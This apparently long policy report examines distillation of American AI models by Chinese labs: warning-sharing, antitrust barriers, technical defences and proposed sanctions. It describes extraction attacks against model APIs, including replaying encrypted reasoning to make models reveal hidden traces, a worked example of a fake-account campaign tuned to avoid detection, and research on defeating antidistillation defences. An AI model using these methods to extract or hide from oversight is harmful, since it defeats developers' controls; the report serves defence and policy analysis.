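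Nathan Lambert has made the most careful case against overreach. He agrees that companies should stop Chinese laboratories from abusing their APIs, but in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he objected to the term "distillation attacks" because it could taint a technique that universities and businesses need. bayesiansapien's (2026) summary of the post names Western academics, smaller laboratories and open-weight developers as the most likely to be hurt by poorly targeted laws, since the Chinese companies would carry on regardless. By July Lambert was more concerned, and he warned in *6 months to live for open models* that new policy could make open models "a permanent second class citizen" (Lambert, 2026).

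Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited those routes. Honest researchers, students and founders now have to pass the same checks. Researchers who test a model's safety may send it thousands of similar prompts, which can look like an extraction campaign. The Frontier Model Forum said that it did not want to discourage legitimate use, but admitted that such use is hard to distinguish from extraction.

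Rules against false identities, stolen credentials and returning after a ban would address much of Lambert's objection, because they would punish the way a distiller gained access rather than distillation itself. They would not satisfy Tan, who wants American open-weight developers to be able to distil frontier models too.

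## How do rival companies and agencies share warnings?

Companies can enforce bans more easily if they warn one another about the distillers they have caught. These warnings contain indicators, which are technical signs of a campaign, such as a network address or a payment pattern.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical campaign, a Chinese developer wants 1.2 million answers to programming problems within a month. It divides the requests equally among three American AI companies and a cloud platform that resells models, and opens 500 accounts with each. Each account sends 600 requests over the month, or about 20 a day, which is normal for a working programmer, so nobody notices.

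Then an engineer at one of the companies, call it Alder, sees that 40 accounts start every request with the same odd instruction. All 40 accounts also connect from the same range of network addresses, and their owners paid with cards from the same small issuer. Alder closes the accounts and sends the address range and the issuer's name to the other two companies and the cloud platform.

Birch, one of the companies that get the warning, has a million customers. Suppose 1 per cent of its honest customers use that card issuer and 0.5 per cent connect from those addresses. If the two traits are unrelated, about 50 honest customers will match both by chance. Birch finds 310 matches, so around 260 probably belong to the campaign. The cloud platform finds that a single reseller pays for nearly all the matching accounts on the platform, which neither Alder nor Birch could have seen.

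If Birch closed every matching account, it would cut off about 50 innocent customers. The real number would probably be higher, because people in the same country often share both a bank and a network. Birch can use the warning to narrow its search, but it still has to check what the users of those accounts have been asking. It also has to act quickly. A distiller can switch to new accounts after a ban, as Alibaba did, so an indicator may be useful for only a few days.

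### What companies share and what they keep

CNAS listed account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts as useful to share, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Two companies that compute the same hash have almost certainly received the same text, and neither has to show it to the other. Sharing hashes would work well against a fixed instruction like Alibaba's, but it would fail if the distiller changed even a comma, because a tiny change produces a completely different hash.

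Companies have good reasons to withhold other things. Customers' names and conversations may be private, and most customers who match an indicator may be innocent. Prices, costs and sales volumes would help competitors set their own prices. Technical details are harder to separate from a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI both lost hidden reasoning to much the same replay trick in the summer of 2026. A warning from whichever company noticed first would have been valuable to the other, but it would also have revealed a weakness in the first company's product to a competitor.

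### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers share warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, and capabilities of concern include help with making biological weapons. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it, and members may share information about the suspected actors, their methods and technical indicators.

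The announcement did not mention distillation. A distillation campaign that uses false identities fits the agreement's category of threats fairly well. But the Forum intended the agreement for major risks to national security and public safety, and a competitor that wants a cheaper programming model does not obviously pose such a risk.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It did not give the number of warnings or an example of a campaign that a warning had stopped.

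The first report of sharing aimed specifically at distillation came on 6 April, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) described this as a plan the companies had announced, which would also include public reports. Bloomberg's account is more cautious about its sourcing and describes sharing that had already begun.

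Even so, the sharing seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security, which quoted his testimony in the summer of 2026, wrote that American companies were not collaborating to stop distillation at all. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report unless "stop" means agreeing on a response. Meserole's testimony allows for that reading, since members could have compared the signs of a campaign without planning what to do about it.

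Membership is another limit. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of them also run the largest American cloud platforms, which widens what the Forum can see. But SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, although the September advisory also lists its Grok models. A campaign that used Grok and one Forum member's model could therefore look small to the Forum. No start-ups or smaller developers are members either. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

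### The federal centre that has not opened

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House proposed a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Many industries already have ISACs, where companies pool warnings about hackers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set up the AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

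In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, described the AI-ISAC project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since. When four members of Congress proposed legal protection for AI warnings in July, their announcement listed the NSA's AI Security Center, CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum as places where companies might coordinate, but not the AI-ISAC. An apparently private organisation that launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025 is easy to mistake for the government's centre.

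The government could use existing information-sharing centres instead of creating a new one, as IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued. That would save time, though staff at a centre built to handle hacking would still have to learn to recognise a distillation campaign.

Companies can also send warnings directly to the government. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains that companies sharing qualifying cyber-threat information keep their legal privileges and protection for proprietary material. Regulators may not use the information to punish them, and the public cannot obtain it under freedom-of-information law. These protections are useful to a company reporting a vulnerability in its own product. The Model Theft Act would add a reporting channel specifically for distillation.

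Information also has to flow the other way, as NSTM-4 promised. A May 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum described exchanges between developers and the government as voluntary and sometimes informal, and called for clearer protections. The government has not consistently provided them. The Department of Homeland Security recently revived a council where companies that run critical infrastructure discuss threats with officials, but without the liability protection that the old council's participants had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

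### Why lawyers hesitate

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and dividing up a market, as illegal per se, meaning no good purpose can excuse them. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

A simple warning is probably legal. The closest precedent is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Building contractors had been ordering cement for the same job from several manufacturers and taking more than they were entitled to. Each manufacturer saw only its own orders, so the manufacturers compared them. The Supreme Court held that sellers may exchange information to protect themselves from fraud if each remains free to decide how to respond. A distiller who spreads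 false accounts over several AI companies is doing something very similar.

The legal risk is much greater when competitors decide together how to respond. A court may call an agreement to refuse a customer a boycott, and an agreement to delay a model restricts output. Arguing that the agreement improves safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. This explains why the Forum's members might discuss how to identify distillation but avoid discussing how to counter it.

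Companies often stay well within what antitrust law allows because a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages. Just Security reported that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason they don't collaborate more. The article's writers have a stake in that account because they developed an earlier version of the bill they were defending. They also accepted that commercial pressure and personal rivalries discourage collaboration. Antitrust law can be a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to help a competitor. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

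### Missing guidance and a law about to expire

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how the agencies judged joint projects and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. Companies could consult the guidelines until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew them as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

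In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. RAND and several other research and advocacy groups urged them to cover AI security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they don't appear to have issued new ones since.

The government has solved a similar problem for warnings about hacking. In April 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. FDD noted that the statement left doubts about information that could reveal business details or affect prices. The statement also could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber-threat information from the antitrust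 laws.

That law lapsed after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, with further gaps. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved its expiry to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, so it was still in force in early December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants restrictions on the agency CISA in return for renewal, because he thinks its past work threatened free speech.

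A renewal would help against distillation only if the law covers it, which is uncertain. Felstead saw some merit in the argument that the existing wording could protect exchanges between AI developers, but according to Just Security, it does not cover the new risks. Coverage may depend on how the distiller gained access. The law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so using stolen API credentials would probably count as a threat, but distilling through a paid account under a real name might not.

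### A safe harbour and the risk of collusion

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill to remove these doubts. It would create a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability, for companies that exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, including distillation by China. It would also let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office. Google was the only frontier developer among the named supporters. The House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee.

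The sponsors included protections against abuse. A summary from the senator's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), explains that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up a market would stay illegal. If sued, a company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only for security. Before coordinating a delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop them.

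Schiff and Banks had proposed an earlier version on 13 July as an amendment to the defence bill, and its text in the Congressional Record (2026) shows where the protections might be weak. Companies would have to notify the attorney general of a planned delay but would not need approval, and the notice would stay secret. The ban on price-fixing and boycotts applied to the clause on sharing information but not to the clause on delays. The 2015 law also bars companies from using it to exchange customer lists or plans for future competition, but the amendment left out both restrictions. The omission has a practical reason, since a list of suspicious accounts is a kind of customer list, though it still removes a useful barrier between competitors.

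The amendment may have been too narrow in another respect. Its clause on stolen models referred to China and to entities that China owns, controls or directs. Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, and the September advisory alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of their campaigns. A plaintiff could argue that warnings about them fell outside the clause. Prosecutors lost the espionage counts against Linwei Ding over a similar distinction between a Chinese company and the Chinese state.

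Senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September, the discussion had shifted to a separate argument about whether AI companies should jointly slow down their research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

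On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The lawsuit does not concern distillation warnings, and its claims are unproven. But it supports the argument that guidance from the agencies would not be enough, because that guidance would not bind customers such as the plaintiffs. The proposed safe harbour would not have prevented the lawsuit either. It would only have given the companies a defence to prove in court.

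In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan in advance. These letters often take months, which is far too slow for a single warning, but one letter could approve a standing procedure for many warnings.

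The panel was judging agreements to slow down, which carry a much higher risk of collusion than sharing card issuers and network addresses. The bill would protect both. A narrower law could protect only the sharing of such indicators and require each company to check a warning and make its own decision. That would leave little room for collusion and give some protection to customers like the 50 at Birch, who could otherwise lose access to every major American model because of one company's mistake.

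Just Security argued that sharing information may not be enough. If several American companies have similar new models, a distiller needs access to only one of them, so a company that limits its release gains little unless the others do the same. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies coordinate releases, but delays would reduce competition and leave the public with fewer choices while they last. Companies that benefit from such a delay should have to get government approval, with a fixed end date, rather than just send a confidential notice.

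## How well do technical defences against distillation work?

An AI company can check who its customers are, search their traffic for distillation campaigns, alter its models' answers to make them less useful for training other models, or hide its models' reasoning. All four burden honest users. Researchers have got round several of the defences that alter answers, though only in experiments with small models. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their newest protections have sharply reduced how much hidden reasoning distillers can get.

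### Verifying customers

A company can verify its customers by asking for proof of identity, such as a business registration, before it grants access. This makes it harder to open false accounts, which most of the reported campaigns relied on.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), since 9 November the company has offered Claude Mythos 5.2, one version of its best model, only to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity work. Other customers can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying capabilities. A distiller that fails verification can therefore still try to copy Fable, and the restriction probably does more to keep hacking skills from criminals than to stop distillation.

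Checking every customer this strictly would shut out many honest ones, including students and founders who have not yet registered a company. A reseller could still pass the check with a genuine business and then sell its access to anyone. A company that buys transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, would not need an account.

### Detecting campaigns from traffic

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary ones, to look for prompts meant to draw out a model's reasoning. Other tools look for groups of accounts acting together. Even an accurate detector has trouble, because distillers are rare among a large company's customers.

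Suppose a company has 3 million accounts, of which 3,000 belong to a distillation campaign, and its detector catches 90 per cent of them, or 2,700. How useful its alarms are depends on how often it flags honest customers by mistake.

| Honest accounts flagged by mistake | Number of honest accounts flagged | Share of all flagged accounts that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,970 | 8% |
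| 0.1% | 2,997 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 90% |

A detector that wrongly flags only one honest customer in a hundred would thus produce eleven false alarms for every correct one. Larger campaigns lower the share of false alarms, but not by enough. If 24,000 of the 3 million accounts were fraudulent, the number Anthropic reported in February, 58 per cent of the alarms would still be false.

Anthropic says its new safeguards have a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). That rate is good if it is measured per account. If it is measured per request, an honest business that sends 1,000 requests could have up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A false alarm that blocks a single answer is a nuisance, but one that closes the account could stop the business from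 working.

Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring several signs before they act. Two unrelated signs that each match 1 per cent of honest customers would both match only 0.01 per cent of them, as in the last row of the table. One of the signs can be a warning from another company.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI now bans whole networks of linked accounts, totalling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. This makes it harder for a distiller to keep using accounts that the detector missed. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because an honest customer who shares a reseller or a network with a distiller may lose access too.

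Detection also has to come early enough to matter. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax collected 13 million exchanges.

### Altering answers so that they teach less

Savani and colleagues proposed one way to spoil answers for a student in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones. Their method gives every candidate token a score,

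s = (log p)/T + λΔ

and picks tokens with probability proportional to exp(s). Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token and T is the temperature. Δ is an estimate of how much the token would harm a student that trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the model writes as usual. The company can't see the distiller's student, so it estimates Δ with a small model of its own.

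A talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* gave results for a teacher model that still solved 80 per cent of a set of maths problems. A student model trained on its altered answers solved about 45 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for one trained on normal answers. Most of the altered reasoning looked sensible, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer-protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

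*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general subjects. Jiang paraphrased the answers at three strengths, replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of them with deliberately wrong ones, cut them off at one of two lengths, or removed the working, leaving only the result. Jiang then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version and gave it three tests.

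Almost none of the defences worked. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the student's score stayed within 7 per cent of its score with unaltered answers. After the heaviest paraphrasing, it did slightly better in mathematics, at 69.4 per cent against 67.8, a difference of eight problems in 500. The wrong answers made it somewhat worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming. Only removing the working had a large effect, cutting the mathematics score to 31.4 per cent, but it did not lower the programming score.

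This is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems, because none of the ten experiments tested the student model before distillation. Alibaba had reported a score of 75.5 per cent for the student model on the full version of the mathematics test. Test conditions differ, but distillation may not have improved the student's mathematics at all, in which case the defences had no gain to prevent. The fall to 31.4 per cent would then mean that training on bare answers damaged a skill the student already had. A competent distiller would notice the damage and discard the data.

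Ma and colleagues (2026) took another approach and rewrote reasoning traces after the teacher had produced them. They, like Jiang and Savani, tested their defence against a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argued that such a test says little unless researchers state what the distiller can do. They proposed specifying three things:

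- the query budget, or how many requests the distiller can send;
- the data budget, or how many different prompts it has;
- the interface profile, or what the API lets it send and see.

A distiller that can send more requests than it has prompts can ask again whenever an answer is wrong. To show that these details matter, Libon and colleagues repeated the antidistillation experiment with the original models and 5,231 school maths problems. Basic cleaning of the collected text significantly raised the student's accuracy without any extra requests.

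Allouah and colleagues (2026) modelled distillation as a game in which the distiller responds to the company's defence. The company alters its model's answers so that the student model trained on them will be as weak as possible, even if the distiller chooses the best way to learn from them. Their student was trained with more weight on the traces expected to improve it most. According to Libon and colleagues' summary, antidistillation defences were significantly less effective against this student than the usual tests suggested.

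*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) presents the broadest challenge to these defences. Earlier studies measured the student straight after distillation, but a serious developer would go on to train it by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Straight after distillation, students trained on the altered answers did worse than one trained on normal answers. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths. It remained at the highest strength, which also made the teacher nearly useless to everyone.

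Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct attempt if the student sometimes makes one. Distillation increases the number of hard problems that the student can solve at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning then trains it to solve them more reliably. The teacher's answers therefore only have to be good enough to help the student succeed occasionally. A distiller that was already planning to use reinforcement learning may not have to do anything extra to overcome the defence.

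Altering answers can make them worse for honest customers. Jiang's heaviest corruption would make three in ten answers deliberately wrong. Javaheri and colleagues thought that even a 10 per cent loss of performance would probably be too much for a company to accept. Secretly altering only suspects' answers, as the US agencies recommended in September, would spare most customers.

Anthropic had already faced an outcry over secret changes to a model's answers. In June it disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would quietly give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier models. Willison (2026) quoted its estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but users could not tell whether they were affected. The measure was separate from Anthropic's distillation safeguards, which were visible to users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it wanted to stop foreign adversaries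 from eroding the American lead in chips and software. Willison reported that after the outcry the company apologised and began openly sending flagged requests to an older model.

Anthropic has also used a milder kind of alteration. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, which showed that the company's API silently added descriptions of fake tools to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that do not exist.

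### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of their recent effort into protecting reasoning traces, after distillers replayed encrypted traces in the summer of 2026 to get the models to write them out.

Anthropic has since tied each piece of encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says that the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed. On four of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. That makes transcripts less useful to a distiller whose original account Anthropic has banned.

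The check on earlier messages covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse from them.

This defence also causes problems for honest developers. Many programs that run Claude for hours shorten the earlier conversation to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Any of these changes can now cause an error. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude may then have to write significantly more text, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has released tools for making the most common changes safely.

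On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the same claim as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning extracted. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the figure would also improve if distillers found a way to evade detection.

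OpenAI published similar results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Six AI models tried to extract protected reasoning from its products. They succeeded in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). At those rates, a distiller would need 270 times as many attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra to collect the same number of traces. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the result may not hold against a method that the six models did not try.

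OpenAI also drops protected reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. Another classifier looks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside programs.

Hiding a model's full reasoning trace may not prevent distillation if the summary shown to users is nearly as useful. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, a student model trained on what the two APIs openly return did about as well in mathematics as one trained on the full hidden traces. They concluded that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to work out roughly how the model reasoned.

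In OpenAI's own experiment, however, student models trained on cybersecurity tasks did better when they learned from exact traces than from summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning. Both results can be true, because the subjects differed and more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap in OpenAI's experiment. A capable distiller would also rework the summaries rather than train on them as they are. OpenAI has an interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting, but its experiment tested cybersecurity, which is much closer to the US government's concerns than school mathematics.

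Hiding reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. O'Shei, a software developer, objected that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to catch errors in an automated process, ideally before it deletes something. A summary of the reasoning gives some warning but may leave out the step where the error occurred.

### What higher costs can achieve

The academic experiments are much smaller than the campaigns they are meant to represent. Jiang used 10,000 prompts, and MiniMax collected 1,300 times as many exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after distillation only to student models with at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. Frontier models are far bigger, and nobody has published a test of these defences on a student that large.

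A large developer can probably overcome altered answers more easily than a university team, since it has more staff and chips to filter the data and continue training. But unlike the university teams, it needs thousands of accounts, and the company it is copying can keep closing them.

The February figures allow a rough estimate of what that costs. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. At that rate, collecting 13 million exchanges would take about 19,500 accounts. If each account cost $20 to set up, the total would be $390,000, plus the fees for using the model. If Anthropic closed each account after a tenth as many exchanges, the distiller would need 195,000 accounts and $3.9 million to set them up.

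A developer that would otherwise spend tens of millions of dollars on training could still afford that many accounts. Opening them would be harder than paying for them, because each needs a plausible name, a payment method and a network address. Reusing any of these creates the links between accounts that detectors look for. A defence that shortens the life of an account therefore also makes the remaining accounts easier to find, because the developer has to open more replacements and is more likely to reuse details.

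新智元 reported that OpenAI says it wants to leave distillers with less data, collected more slowly and at a higher cost. The slower pace may matter most, because a distiller that needs ten months instead of one will probably finish after the model's owner has replaced it. Smaller distillers may give up. A well-funded one will compare the cost with its alternatives, such as doing more reinforcement learning on its own chips or distilling an open-weight model whose licence allows it. If those alternatives are nearly as good, driving it away from American APIs will do it little harm.

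## What penalties and restrictions has Washington used?

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have penalised any company specifically for distillation. Officials have threatened sanctions, Congress has considered a bill on distillation, and the Commerce Department has tightened its chip controls.

| Measure | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
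| Entity List | Exports of American goods, software and technology to a listed company | Available, but not used for distillation |
| Blocking sanctions | Almost all dealings between Americans and the company | Available, but not used for distillation |
| Trade-secret sanctions law of 2022 | Varies, up to a full block | Used in October over the files Linwei Ding took from Google |
| Model Theft Act | Would set up a procedure for identifying, listing and blocking distillers | Proposed |
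| November chip rule | Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad | In force, whether or not a company distils |

In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the bill and put the accused labs on the Entity List.

### What listing or blocking a company would do

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to export to. The requirement covers anything subject to American export rules, including some foreign-made products that use American technology. Officials often start by presuming that they will refuse an application. A committee from several departments adds companies by majority vote if it finds that they act against American national security or foreign policy interests. It could list a company that distils American AI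 models on that ground without a new law.

A listing might do a Chinese AI developer less harm than the name suggests. Sellers already need a licence to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. The Commerce Department has also traditionally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, so selling a model's answers to a listed company might still be legal. A listing does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. Much of the damage would come from suppliers and investors who prefer to avoid a listed company altogether.

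Two companies in Anthropic's September report were already on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to distillation. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Anthropic caught Zhipu collecting Claude's answers in the summer of 2026. Zhipu could not have got off the list by giving up distillation, so its case is weak evidence on whether listing deters the practice, but it shows that a listed company can go on collecting answers.

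Blocking sanctions are much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and freeze any of the target's property that is in the United States or held by Americans. Americans then may not pay the company, host its services or sign contracts with it without the Treasury's permission. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison. Foreign banks usually avoid blocked companies too, because they need access to dollars. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would have far more to lose than a start-up whose customers and investors are mostly Chinese.

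Blocking would also affect Americans who use Chinese models. Just Security warned that companies would face hard questions if they had built products on a blocked developer's open-weight models. Cursor, for example, would have to determine whether it could legally keep using the Moonshot weights on which it built Composer 2. IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. A court might also exempt published weights, but that argument is largely untested.

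### How the Model Theft Act would work

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April 2026, with John Moolenaar as cosponsor. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting round access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer that the aim was to build or improve another model from the volume and timing of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

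The bill covers any foreign company that carries out such an attack. This would include a French start-up that trained a model on Claude's answers under its own name, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Elon Musk's xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train its own, but the bill would not cover it because it is American. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to users in China or Russia who could not otherwise get access, as many transfer stations do. It exempts services that only disguise a user's location to protect free expression.

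The bill would give the government 180 days from enactment to determine who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the accounts. The government would also have to look for material help from foreign governments, count attempted attacks over the previous two years and assess the damage. It would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment and update the report every year for three years. The bill originally assigned the assessment to the State Department, but IAPS notes that the committee moved it to Commerce.

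Companies identified as attackers in the past year would go on a public list for up to five years. Just Security expected the reports and the list to show how much each laboratory depended on distillation, which it considered the most important missing evidence. But the bill calls for information on methods and on economic and security consequences, not directly on dependence, and an official could provide that information without estimating how much worse a Chinese model would have been without American models' answers.

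Within the same 210 days, the committee that runs the Entity List would have to vote on adding companies to it. The vote would cover affiliates at least half owned by an offender, so a company could not escape by using a subsidiary. But the bill as introduced requires a vote only for attacks after the first assessment is complete. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote might cover only 30 days of activity. DeepSeek could appear in the report for everything it did in 2025 and 2026 without facing a mandatory vote, provided it had stopped. The limit may be meant to give companies a chance to reform, or it may be a drafting mistake. The committee could still use its existing powers to list a company for earlier conduct.

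The bill would allow but not require the president to block the property of any identified company under IEEPA, including for past attacks. It would also require Commerce to open a confidential channel for developers to quickly report attacks and suspicious account sellers. Reporting would be voluntary, and the bill would not require officials to warn companies in return, though Just Security presumed that information would flow both ways in practice.

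### The bill's uncertain place in the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Huizenga submitted an amendment containing the bill's definitions to the House Rules Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That month FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD, endorsed the bill as a way to stop China from getting round chip controls by distilling American models.

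December's defence bill concentrates on chips. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the bill includes language from three others. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China, the Match Act would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would make it easier to find smuggled chips. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills a few days earlier, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

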